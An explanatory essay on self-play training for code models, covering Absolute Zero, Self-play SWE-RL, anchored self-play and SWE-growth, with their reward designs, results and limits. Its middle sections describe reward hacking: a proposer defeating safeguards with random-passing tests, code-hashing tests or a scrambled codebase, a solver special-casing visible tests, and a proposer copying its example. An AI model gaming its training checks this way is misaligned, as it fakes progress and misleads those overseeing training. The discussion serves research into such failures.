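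Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about self-play in general in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that the proposer and solver both draw on the information in one model's pretrained weights, and that rearranging this fixed information creates no new information in the strict sense. Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend that such systems seek new material from outside.

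A closed system can still learn a lot because, with limited computing power, having information in principle is different from being able to use it. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. "Find an input" tasks use the same imbalance, because running a program forwards can be much easier than working backwards from its output.

The interpreter objection is therefore strong for knowledge that depends on people and particular systems, but much weaker for algorithms and reasoning about code. Self-play could in principle make a model much better than people at such reasoning, but the model would still need another source to learn what a hospital's billing software has to do. Wei and colleagues address this by basing the tasks on real repositories.

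### Starting from random weights

Absolute Zero cannot show how much self-play teaches without human data, because its base model was already trained on so much of it. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) instead starts with two small networks whose parameters are random. A *generator* writes programs, and a *learner* tries to predict their output one byte at a time (a byte is a number from 0 to 255, enough to store one ordinary character).

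The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Its language has eight basic instructions, plus ten shortcuts for common combinations. Any string of these instructions and shortcuts will run, so the generator cannot make a syntax error.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding outputs that were hard to predict. But random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be, and they teach nothing. The reward they chose instead measures whether a program's output builds on what the learner has been learning:

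r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

∇L(y) describes how the learner's error on output y depends on each parameter. The difference θ_past − θ_now shows how the parameters have moved since the halfway point of the training so far, and P rescales each parameter. The reward is large when learning from y would move the parameters along the same line as before. Material the learner has mastered produces almost no change, and noise produces changes in no consistent direction, so neither earns much reward.

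Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on human-made and natural data that it had never trained on, including web text, source code, images, music, speech and DNA. Its predictions improved steadily with more computation. They chose some training settings by checking results on web text and DNA, so natural data had a small indirect influence. The learner could also pick up simple rules, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples in its input without further training.

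The generator mattered far more here than the proposer did in Absolute Zero. The learner progressed much more slowly when it trained on programs picked at random from the same language. The generator had found programs for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while a sample of 164 million random programs contained none. An adapting source of tasks may be more valuable when the learner starts untrained, since most random programs are useless to it. Absolute Zero's proposer could already write competent programs when its training began.

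For each kind of data, the error followed

L(C) = E + A · C⁻ᵇ

where C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that more computation does not remove, and A and b are constants fitted to the results. For Python source code b was 0.113, so halving the gap between the error and its floor takes about 460 times as much computation. A published exponent for training directly on code is 0.17, which gives a factor of about 60. On web text, self-play had a slightly higher exponent than published results for ordinary training. That doesn't make the two equally good, because the floor can be much higher without human data.

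Cowsik and colleagues explain the floor by separating two kinds of information. Some patterns, such as repetition and nesting, turn up in data of every sort. Other information is *contingent*, meaning that it depends on the particular world the data came from, like the names of a library's functions or the leap-year rule. They write the error as

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/D_cᵝ + C/D_uᵞ

where N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information and D_u is the amount of universal structure (A, B and C are constants here). Self-play can keep increasing D_u, which shrinks the last term. It leaves D_c where it was, so the third term remains. This is an interpretation of the results, not something the experiments tested separately, but it puts Wei and colleagues' objection in mathematical form: practice can continue without limit while the error approaches a level it cannot go below.

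The system is still a very long way from useful coding. Its largest networks have fewer than 25 million parameters, about 300 times fewer than the main Absolute Zero models. In one set of tests, learners with a million parameters predicted C source code at 4.16 bits per byte, compared with 8 for random guessing. That is like choosing the next character from about 18 equally likely ones, which is much better than chance but nowhere near enough to write a program. Cowsik and colleagues tested only whether the learner could predict existing code, not whether it could write any. Training on artificial grammars designed by people gave better predictions of text and code than self-play did, though self-play was better on images, music and speech.

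Self-play may be more practical as preparation for training on human data. Cowsik and colleagues further trained a network on natural data after it had finished self-play. It needed 421 million tokens of image data to converge, compared with 588 million for a network that started with random parameters. For audio, it needed 320 million tokens compared with 496 million. It also learned faster on text. The advantage had shrunk considerably by the end of training, and these figures leave out the computation spent on self-play. The comparison did not include source code.

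## Self-play SWE-RL: one model plants bugs and repairs them

Self-play SWE-RL (software engineering reinforcement learning) applies the proposer and solver arrangement to real software. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published it in December 2025, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The model first acts as proposer, breaking a working program and hiding the damage from the program's tests, and then as solver, repairing the program. Unlike Absolute Zero, whose model made up its own programs, Self-play SWE-RL uses programs written by people, so its tasks can draw on what programmers know about payments, calendars or file formats.

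Each task starts from a Docker image, a packaged copy of a repository and the other software it needs to run. The model gets a command line and an editor, but no information about which language the program is in, how to run the tests or what bugs users have reported. Ordinary reinforcement learning on software tasks takes more preparation because people have to supply a description of each problem, the right tests and the commands that run them.

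The method still depends on a lot of human work. The proposer must build its task on test files already in the repository, and enough of those tests must pass. A project without a decent test suite is therefore of little use, and the programmers who wrote the tests provide the specification of each task.

### A bug in five files

In an invented example, a calendar library has a correct leap-year function, and one of its tests checks the years 2024, 2023, 2000 and 1900. The proposer deletes the rule about century years from the function, so the test fails on 1900. It then deletes the line that checks 1900 from the test, which passes again even though the function is still wrong.

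The proposer hands in five files:

- `bug_inject.diff` makes the changes that break the program. (A diff is a list of changes to files, which a computer can apply or reverse.)
- `test_weaken.diff` removes or weakens the tests that would catch the bug.
- `test_script.sh` runs the chosen tests.
- `test_parser.py` reads the output and lists which tests passed and which failed.
- `test_files.txt` names the test files that the system restores to their original state before it judges a repair, so a solver gains nothing by editing them.

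The system then checks the bug by running the code. The main checks are:

- On the original program, the script has to run a minimum number of tests successfully.
- The bug has to change a minimum number of code files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail.
- Weakening the tests has to make some of the failing ones pass.
- Every changed file has to matter. The system restores one file at a time, and at least one failing test must then pass.

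The last check stops the proposer from padding a bug with irrelevant edits, but it also excludes some realistic bugs. If every failing test needs fixes in two files to pass, restoring either file alone leaves them all failing, and the system rejects the bug.

Wei and colleagues instruct the proposer either to delete large pieces of code or to look through the project's history and undo earlier changes, such as bug fixes. In both cases the program must still run, so that the tests fail because of what the code does and not because of a syntax error.

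### What the solver sees

The solver gets the broken program with its weakened tests. The system deletes the project's history, which would reveal the original code. The task description is `test_weaken.diff` in reverse, plus a short request to fix the code, which fails these improved tests. In the calendar example, the solver would see a new line requiring that 1900 not be a leap year. To judge the repair, the system restores the original test files and runs them. The solver gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

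A model that knew only the "divisible by 4" rule for leap years could learn something about the calendar from this task. But it could also pass by adding a special case for 1900, because it can see the test. Wei and colleagues did not observe this kind of cheating, though they suggest keeping some tests hidden in future.

Failed repairs become new tasks. Suppose the solver treats every century year as a non-leap year, which fixes 1900 but breaks 2000. The system can leave that faulty repair in the program and give it to the solver as a new task. Wei and colleagues call the result a *higher-order bug*. Such bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make while writing code, and they come from the solver's current mistakes. The team stops after one such round because further rounds are more likely to repeat existing bugs.

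### Hard but solvable bugs

The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s, typically measured over eight attempts:

- r = −1 if the bug fails any of the checks
- r = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
- r = 1 − 1.8s otherwise

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a valid bug earns on average

R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

When all eight attempts fail, the last term makes the proposer's reward −0.8 instead of the 1 that the formula for other solve rates would give.

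| True chance of success, p | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | almost 0% | −0.35 |

The proposer's average reward is highest at p ≈ 0.26, when the solver repairs the bug about a quarter of the time. Absolute Zero's reward peaks at the same point, because R(p) is 1.8 times that system's average reward for a valid task, minus 0.8. The peak depends on the number of attempts, and with 64 it would move to about 0.06, because that many attempts would rarely all fail even on a bug that hard.

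Eight attempts give only a rough idea of how hard a bug is. A bug that the solver repairs one time in ten gets a reward of −0.8 in 43% of sets of eight attempts and 0.775 in another 38%.

### Gains on real issues

Wei and colleagues started with a version of Code World Model, Meta's open 32-billion-parameter model, saved before its reinforcement learning. They trained it for 150 steps on 512 GPUs, using 448 to generate attempts and 64 to update the model. They then tested it on two sets of real software problems described in ordinary English. SWE-bench Verified has 500 human-checked problems, and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 meant to be closer to complex commercial work.

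Self-play raised the score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Comparisons between two models on SWE-bench Verified have a standard error of about 2 points, so a gain of 10.4 is very unlikely to be noise. A difference of two or three points between versions of the system would be much harder to distinguish from noise.

The team also trained the same model on human data, with the same settings and repositories. This baseline received issue descriptions, tests and the commands to run them. The self-play model stayed ahead of it on both benchmarks throughout training, even though only the baseline had practised on English descriptions like those in the benchmarks. One likely reason is that the proposer can plant many different bugs in a repository for which people have written only a few suitable issues. The result suggests that self-play makes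 better use of a given set of repositories, though a developer could train on both kinds of task.

The experiment provides little evidence of how far this method can go. When Wei and colleagues tried to scale training further, it became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish. They do not know whether the settings, the long attempts or self-play itself caused this. Other teams re-ran the method on other models and found smaller gains. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, and *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified after three rounds.

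### Where the gains came from

Wei and colleagues tested whether competition between the proposer and solver drove the improvement by removing it. They gave the proposer 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, regardless of how the solver did, so the proposer had no reason to make bugs hard. The solver's combined results on the two benchmarks were almost as good as with competition. The competition, which is the part that most resembles Go, may therefore explain little of the gain.

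Wei and colleagues suggest that the solve rate is too weak and noisy a signal. Many things affect it, and the proposer has to infer them all from a single number. The proposer also has a harder target, because it has to hit an intermediate solve rate, while the solver only has to succeed more often. The average reward doesn't help much, since it stays between 0.31 and 0.37 for any p from 0.20 to 0.35. Bugs that are too easy or too hard waste computation but do no other harm.

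Other changes mattered more:

- *Repair only.* The team trained a model to repair a fixed set of valid, solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs. It did worse than the full system.
- *Planting only.* A model that trained only on planting bugs got worse at repairing real issues.
- *Kinds of bug.* With a plain request for bugs, the proposer mostly made trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1, and the solver learned least. Deleting large pieces of code worked better. A mixture of deletions and undone historical changes worked best.

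The repair-only result suggests that a changing supply of tasks matters. As in Absolute Zero, the two roles share one network, so the tasks change as the solver learns. But the repair-only model also got no practice planting bugs, which involves learning how a project works, running its tests and breaking code they cover. One could separate the two explanations by giving a solver a steady supply of new bugs from a proposer that never trains.

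A separate experiment also suggests that the checks matter more than the contest. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to set and solve tasks that involved predicting a program's output. In some runs, a task entered training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. Accuracy in these runs rose from about 14% to 67–71%, even when the solver's reward was based on agreement among its own answers. Without the check, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward, including one based on Python's true output. The proposer had filled the training data with programs that had no single right answer, such as those whose output changed from run to run.

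### The missing opponent

Long self-play is safe in Go because the game is zero-sum, so a player with the right strategy can secure the value of the game against anyone. The two rewards in Self-play SWE-RL come close to cancelling out as well. Averaged over its attempts at a bug, the solver gets 2s − 1. If at least one attempt succeeds, adding the proposer's reward gives

(2s − 1) + (1 − 1.8s) = 0.2s

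so one role's gain is nearly the other's loss. But if every attempt fails, the solver gets −1 and the proposer −0.8, and both lose.

That exception is deliberate. In a strictly zero-sum version, the proposer would do best by planting bugs that nobody can repair. The game-theoretic guarantee would still hold, but it would be useless, because the value of the game would be failure at every task, which the solver can achieve without learning anything. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) makes the same point about training environments in general. In Go, by contrast, both players have the same moves, and neither can win by making the game unwinnable for both.

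Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried the strictly zero-sum version with a small Llama model that wrote instructions and then followed them. In some runs the game degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". For example, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that helped, because the model that scored its answers rewarded this. Kuba and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a quality score to both roles' rewards, which meant the game was no longer zero-sum. *J-Zero* (2026) presents a later system with a separate judge, and also describes its game as adversarial but not strictly zero-sum, because the proposer has to keep its tasks valid and varied.

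Another remedy is to add a third player. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), an adversary builds an environment for two agents, the one being trained and the adversary's ally. The adversary's reward is the amount by which the ally outperforms the agent in training, so an impossible environment gives the adversary no reward. This difference estimates the trained agent's *regret*, or how much better the best possible strategy would have done. The game is zero-sum in regret, and in theory it leads to a strategy whose worst-case regret is as low as possible.

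That still does not ensure that the agent keeps learning. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example with two kinds of maze. In one kind, a corridor ends in a fork, and the agent cannot see which side the goal is on. The correct side scores 1 and the wrong side −1, so guessing averages 0 and the regret is 1. The other kind is an ordinary maze, worth 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so its regret never exceeds 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the fork, where the agent can only guess, and the agent rarely practises the ordinary mazes, where it could improve.

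### Tasks that no learning makes easier

An appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper shows how a clever proposer could build something like that fork out of software. Its aim would be to fix the solver's success rate at the most profitable level, about 0.26, whatever the solver does. The proposer could get round one safeguard after another:

1. If it can write tests, it can write one that ignores the code and passes at random with probability 0.26.
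2. If the system insists that a test give the same verdict every time, the test can calculate a random-looking number from the text of the code. The same repair then always gets the same verdict, but every new repair is another draw in the lottery.
3. If the original program has to pass, the test can recognise the original text and let it through.
4. If the tests are off limits, the proposer can put the random failure into the program itself and scramble the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver cannot find it.

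In the last case, the solver gains nothing by changing the program. The proposer always earns its maximum average reward of 0.37, and neither role can improve. Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy, though they note the term is not quite exact, because the solver could still make its own results worse.

By the formula for information per result, each attempt at such a task yields about 0.82 bits, the same as an ideal task. But chance decides the result, so those bits carry no information about programming. In Go, a success rate near one half shows that the two players are well matched, and the loser can find a better move, but between a proposer and a solver, a good success rate shows only that some attempts pass and others fail.

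Self-play SWE-RL blocks the simplest form of this trick by judging repairs with the repository's original tests. The proposer still writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reports the results, so those would need guarding too. Wei and colleagues present the strategies as theoretical and doubt that even a superintelligent proposer would devise them without knowing how its training worked.

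That offers only limited reassurance, because reinforcement learning can find a loophole in small steps without any model understanding it. For example, making code slightly harder to read might slightly lower the solve rate and raise the reward. *CompassPlay* reports that a proposer found a simpler loophole in a theorem-proving experiment. The proposer was shown an example and rewarded for new theorems that would train the solver in the same direction. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the example. A lower reward for near-copies then suppressed the copying.

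The noisy solve rate may have protected Self-play SWE-RL from such behaviour, because a proposer that learns little from the solver's results is unlikely to discover how to manipulate them. A clearer signal might make competition more useful, but it would also make exploitation easier to learn.

### Tunnel vision

A proposer can also stop useful progress with legitimate tasks. In an example from Wei and colleagues, if the solver finds long multiplication hard, the proposer can set only multiplication problems and adjust the number of digits until the success rate is right. They point out that this strategy needs no special control over the tests, so it could also occur in Absolute Zero.

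A rough calculation shows how long the proposer could keep this up. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand takes about n² small multiplications. If the solver gets each one wrong with probability ε, and one mistake spoils the answer, it succeeds with probability

p = (1 − ε)^(n²)

With an error rate of 1%, 12-digit numbers give a success rate of about 0.24. If training cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the proposer can move to 37-digit numbers and get a success rate of about 0.25. The proposer's reward hardly changes, and the solver's error rate has fallen tenfold on a task that calculators already do perfectly.

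This weakens the best argument for unbounded progress, which is that there is no limit to the length of task a system can complete. Here the tasks get longer as the solver gets more accurate. The growth would look impressive on a graph, but almost none of it would help anyone write software. Wei and colleagues expect even this narrow progress to stop eventually, since the solver presumably cannot learn to multiply numbers of unlimited length.

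Software has similar tunnels. The proposer could hide one type of bug behind increasingly confusing code. It could also chain together bugs of medium difficulty and require the solver to fix them all. If the solver fixes each bug with a probability of 70%, it succeeds on a chain of four 24% of the time. If it improves to 90% per bug, a chain of 13 brings its success rate back to about 25%. Longer chains teach some persistence, but not how to fix any new kind of bug.

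A proposer may also run short of new tasks even when it isn't exploiting anything. In a run by Pu and colleagues that kept the check, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from tasks it had already collected, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. Late in a comparable run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs still qualified for training. Even when the proposer finds plenty of valid bugs, many can be too easy or too hard for the current solver to learn from. Liang and colleagues examined 63 generated bugs and found that the solver's four attempts had all failed or all succeeded on 79% of them.

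### The case for limited self-play

Wei and colleagues draw a conclusion that sets their system apart from AlphaZero. In a zero-sum game, more self-play explores the rules more fully and produces better players. In their game, they do not want the proposer to explore the rules fully. They recommend three precautions:

- Base the tasks on a large and varied supply of real code or documents.
- Keep the proposer close to the behaviour its instructions produced at the start, and end self-play before it falls into tunnel vision. It can still learn to make valid bugs and to judge difficulty a little better.
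- Do not use self-play to improve a model's ordinary language without continued exposure to how people write now.

The third precaution comes from the difference between beating an opponent and working with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested player accepts any positive offer, so two such programs can reach a deal, but people often reject offers they find unfair. Language can likewise turn into a private shorthand, which Wei and colleagues compare to the acronym-filled writing of closed software teams. When they asked their model to write bug reports in English, the reports copied the tests, contradicted themselves or were all much the same.

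The advice is hard to reconcile with the paper's hope that agents will gather experience from repositories until they exceed people at understanding, changing and creating software. AlphaZero could train for as long as DeepMind liked because exploiting the rules of Go is the same as playing it well, whereas a model can exploit the rules of the bug game without programming well. If self-play has to stop early, most of the long-run improvement has to come from something else, and the paper suggests more and better outside material. The team found that variety in this material matters. Training on just 23 repositories that appear in the benchmarks, using versions from before the test problems, worked no better than training on a larger number of other repositories.

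Limited self-play could still produce superhuman skill at repairing software, because no human judge sets the reward and a model can practise on far more bugs than any programmer will ever see. The hope of creating software beyond human ability has less support. Every task begins with a program that people wrote and that already passes its tests, so the original program is always a correct answer. Even when the proposer deletes a whole file, the solver is rebuilding something that once existed. It never has to design a new program or judge whether one is worth having.

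Wei and colleagues list building new software from scratch as future work. They point out that such projects can take months and thousands of connected decisions, and that unit tests cannot fully check the result. Models could add to the supply of repositories by writing new programs, but they would also write the tests, so a program and its tests could share a mistake.

A developer who follows the advice to keep self-play shallow also needs a way to tell when to stop, such as tracking the solver's results on problems that people have reported in real software. The developer can't rely on the proposer's reward, because a bug that the solver fixes only by luck can earn the same score as an excellent one, or on the solver's success rate, because the proposer is trying to hold it steady.

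## Generated bugs that drift away from real ones

A Go program practises the same game it is judged on, but software work has no fixed list of tasks. Programmers add features, repair old code and connect services, and in a few years they will use libraries that nobody has written yet. Practice at one part of this work may not help with another. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write functions from descriptions. Its score at writing them rose from 21.7% to 31.8%, while its average score at repairing faulty functions fell from 25.8% to about 24%.

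Self-play can widen such a gap because the model also chooses what it practises. As an invented example, suppose a model repairs 60% of everyday bugs and 20% of contrived ones, and further self-play changes these figures to 55% and 70%. If nine in ten of its own tasks are contrived, its success rate in training rises from 24% to 68.5%. But if only one in twenty of its users' bugs is contrived, its success rate on those bugs falls from 58% to about 56%.

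### Valid bugs and realistic bugs

Tests can confirm that a generated change is a bug, but not that a programmer would ever make it. For example, a programmer writing a leap-year function might forget the rule about century years and get 1900 wrong. A proposer could instead take a correct function and add a condition that makes it return False for 2024 and no other leap year. Both versions run and fail a test suite that covers 1900 and 2024.

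Self-play SWE-RL limits this problem by having its proposer delete code or undo past changes in real repositories. Choi and colleagues let their proposer edit a function however it liked. For each of 900 Python tasks, it took a correct solution and wrote four broken versions. The solver then tried four times to repair each version, with the task description and the test output to help it. The proposer's reward depended on the solve rate s:

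- r = −1 if the program did not run or passed every test
- r = −0.2 if s = 0 or s = 1
- r = 1 otherwise

A bug that no programmer has ever written earns the same reward as one that programmers write every week, if the solver repairs each half the time.

This self-play worked by its own measure. Later versions of the proposer planted bugs that were harder for an unchanged solver to repair, and later versions of the solver repaired more of the bugs planted by an unchanged proposer.

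### The same tasks with bugs from four sources

To find out whether the gains carried over, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark called BugSourceBench. Comparing bugs from different projects would not have settled the matter, because one project may simply be harder than another. They therefore used the same 127 tasks, descriptions and tests throughout, and changed only the source of the broken program:

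- *Human.* Annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution, imitating common mistakes.
- *Human-edited AI.* GPT-5 mini wrote an incorrect solution, and annotators changed it but kept it incorrect.
- *Qwen.* The model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tried to solve the task and got it wrong.
- *gpt-oss.* OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did the same.

The source of a bug makes a large difference even for a strong model like GPT-5.2, which repaired 67.7% of the human bugs but only 44.9% of Qwen's errors. A likely reason is that annotators leave most of a correct program in place when they add a bug, while a model's failed attempt may take the wrong approach from the start.

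The model being trained was also Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the Qwen bugs test it on the kind of error it makes itself. The table gives the percentage of bugs it repaired when given one attempt at each.

| Source of the bugs | No training | Solver only | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Human-edited AI | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
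| gpt-oss | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

During ordinary self-play, benchmark results improved at first and later declined, most of all on the two sources that involved people. Choi and colleagues attribute the decline to the solver continuing to adapt to the proposer's bugs as those bugs drifted away from realistic ones.

The self-play model in the table still beats the untrained one on human bugs, probably because its score comes from before the worst of the decline. The team used a separate set of tasks to choose which version of each model to report. Another self-play run averaged only 20.9% and repaired 31.7% of the human bugs, far below the untrained model. The difference between the two runs is large and unexplained, so the size of the damage is uncertain. With a different starting model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, self-play lowered the score on human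 bugs from 51.6% to 50.8%, a difference of one program out of 127.

Using separate models for the proposer and the solver did not prevent the drift. Choi and colleagues therefore attribute it to the reward, which is based on how difficult the bugs are, not how realistic.

A perfect verifier would not solve this either, because drift is a separate problem from false positives. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes self-play in theorem proving, where software can check every proof exactly. When the proposer did not see the problems the researchers wanted solved, it still produced plenty of hard problems, but they were "completely useless for solving more target problems". In another run, without the guide that gave clumsy problems less weight, the proposer ended up writing theorems with long conclusions, often made of many clauses joined by "or".

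### Anchoring self-play to real bugs

Choi and colleagues reduced the drift with a reference set of 900 bugs made from the training tasks, 225 from each of the four sources. They used the set in two ways.

First, in some rounds they gave the solver a reference bug for the task instead of the proposer's bug. The proposer learned nothing from these rounds, since it had not written the bug.

Second, they rewarded the proposer for bugs that resembled the reference set. A separate model turned each edit into a list of numbers, so that similar edits got similar lists. The system measured how close a new edit was to the five nearest reference edits and adjusted the reward for a valid bug:

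r = r₀ + 0.2 · clip(sim − B)

Here r₀ is the original reward, sim is the similarity, B is its running average over recent bugs, and "clip" keeps the adjustment within a fixed range. The proposer earns a higher reward when it writes bugs that are more realistic than its recent ones.

An adjustment this small can still have a strong effect, because training compares the four broken versions of a function with one another. If the solver repairs each version on some attempts but not all, every version has an original reward of 1, so their adjusted rewards differ only because of similarity.

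Mixing alone raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, and the similarity reward alone raised it to 30.9%. Together they raised it to 36.1%, far more than the sum of the separate gains. Even with realistic bugs mixed in, the solver spends most of its time on the proposer's bugs, so it helps if those are realistic too.

Having real bugs to train on does not fully explain the gain. The solver-only model in the table practised on the same reference bugs, along with new ones from a proposer that never changed, and averaged 27.9%. Training a model to copy the correct solutions to reference bugs lowered its average to about 21% and its score on human bugs from 58.3% to 46.5%.

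These comparisons also help explain why the proposer seemed to matter so little in Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL. With reference bugs mixed into practice, training the proposer added 1.6 points over leaving it fixed, and 8.2 points when the proposer also had a reward for realism. A proposer that adapts may help a good deal, provided that something besides difficulty guides it.

About three quarters of the improvement over ordinary self-play was on errors made by language models. On human bugs the difference was 1.3 points, or fewer than two programs. A score near 60% on 127 programs has a standard error of about 4 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

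The benchmark also favours anchoring, because the reference bugs and the test bugs came from the same four sources. On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 faulty Python programs, the untrained model repaired 55.0%, the self-play model 58.7% and the anchored model 60.3%, so anchoring added only 1.6 points over ordinary self-play. When the team trained and tested on separate parts of DebugBench, anchored self-play reached 66.3%, compared with 58.7% for ordinary self-play.

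Anchoring helped even with a reference set of only 50 bugs, and larger sets helped more. A company that collects bug reports every day could easily supply 50 examples.

### What counts as a realistic bug

Even the human bugs in BugSourceBench are not quite natural, because the annotators planted them on purpose. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared deliberate bugs with accidental ones. In some runs they asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to plant bugs. In other runs they asked it to add a feature, and kept the result if the new code broke an existing test.

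They then took a 32-billion-parameter model that had already trained on about 5,600 successful repairs and trained it on another 1,200, of either deliberate or accidental bugs. Repairs of deliberate bugs left its score on SWE-bench Verified at 49.9%, while repairs of accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%. A 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 41.1% to 40.4% after the same training, so the advantage of accidental bugs is small and may not be reliable.

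Whether a bug looks realistic also depends on the measure. The accidental bugs had a fairly similar mix of types to those in real repositories, including logic errors and faulty bookkeeping. But the changes that caused them touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

The supply of accidental bugs may also shrink as the model improves because, as Sonwane and colleagues point out, a better model breaks fewer things when it adds a feature. Self-play in Go doesn't have this problem, since a stronger player is also a stronger opponent.

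### Tasks that give no learning signal

A realistic bug can still be useless for training if it is far too hard or too easy. This follows from *group-relative* training, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt with the others. Liang and colleagues, whose system SWE-growth appeared in November 2026, apply Absolute Zero's formula to the attempts at a single task:

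A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the reward for one attempt (1 for a repair and 0 for a failure), r̄ is the average for the group and σ is the spread. A positive A makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative A makes them less likely.

If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the spread is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, every reward equals the average, so every A is zero and the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. The same happens if all four succeed. (In practice the formula has a tiny constant added to σ, to avoid dividing by zero.)

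If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts has mixed results with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

For four attempts, this is 87.5% when p is one half but only about 19% when p is 0.05.

Liang and colleagues examined 63 planted bugs. Fifty gave no signal because the solver failed all four attempts on 47 of them and succeeded in all four on the other three. The useful bugs came from only a few of the original repository issues.

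In a later set of bugs from the same project, doubling the number of attempts from four to eight raised the share of groups with mixed results from 49% to 55%, but SWE-growth's final benchmark score rose only from 31.7% to 32.0%. More attempts can turn up a rare success, but they also use more computation and don't help much with a bug that the solver has almost no chance of repairing.

### Adding a teacher

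SWE-growth gets more out of the hard bugs by bringing in a second model as a teacher. The solver and proposer both start from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. The teacher is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a stronger model that does not change during training. Each round has five steps:

1. The proposer plants bugs in real repositories, starting from 101 issues that programmers had already resolved.
2. The solver tries to repair each bug four times. If it ever fails, the teacher tries four times too.
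3. If the solver always failed and the teacher succeeded at least twice, the solver trains on the teacher's repairs.
4. The solver tries again. Reinforcement learning uses the bugs on which it now has mixed results and the teacher still does better.
5. The proposer gets a reward for each bug that proved useful in step 3 or step 4.

The teacher repaired 17 of the 47 bugs that the solver had never fixed. In a small test, the solver trained briefly on repairs like these and then retried five bugs it had always failed to fix. It now fixed three of them on some attempts but not others, which made those three usable for reinforcement learning.

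The table shows scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. The solver scored 27.7% before any training, and the teacher scored 38.5%.

| Training | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without the teacher | 28.2 | 28.6 | 29.1 |
| Self-play with the teacher's repairs | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| SWE-growth | 28.5 | 30.2 | 31.7 |

Before self-play began at round 0, the solver had briefly imitated repairs by Kimi K3, a large open model, so even the first row includes some outside help. Without that preparation, SWE-growth reached 30.5%.

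The second and third rows use the same teacher, so choosing the right tasks for the current solver seems to matter too. Liang and colleagues also compared their rule for choosing reinforcement learning tasks with a random choice of the same number of mixed-result bugs. In round 2, the solver scored 31.7% with their rule and 30.5% with the random choice.

Self-play without the teacher gained 0.9 points from round 0 to round 2. The scores are averages of three test runs with a standard deviation of a little over 1 point, so the standard error of that gain is about 1 point, and the true gain may be zero. SWE-growth's final lead of 2.6 points over self-play is more convincing. But all three runs tested the same trained models, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

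Training was also very short. In round 1, the SWE-growth solver received 14 updates, five from imitation and nine from reinforcement learning. Self-play SWE-RL, which gained far more on the same benchmark, trained for 150 steps. The flat result in the first row is therefore weak evidence that self-play runs out of useful tasks.

The conclusions are also limited because neither study tested how model size affects drift. The solver has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and Choi and colleagues used models of about 7 billion parameters on single functions. A larger model might repair more of the hard bugs by itself or write more varied ones. It might also be better at finding strange bugs that satisfy the reward, so drift could decrease or increase with size.

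### Learning from a weaker teacher

The results with other teachers suggest that the solver's progress depends only loosely on the teacher's ability and need not be limited by it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 51.2% itself, brought the solver to 31.1%, slightly below the result with the default teacher. Qwen3.5-9B was weaker than the untrained solver, solving 192 of the benchmark's 731 problems compared with 199. It could still repair some bugs that the solver could not, and after training with it, the solver fixed 208 of the 688 problems that all the models had completed, up from 195.

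A gain of 13 problems is about what chance could produce. Still, the idea is plausible, because two models of similar strength make different mistakes and each can produce repairs that are useful to the other. KataGo's self-play lacked this difference because both players had the same blind spot.

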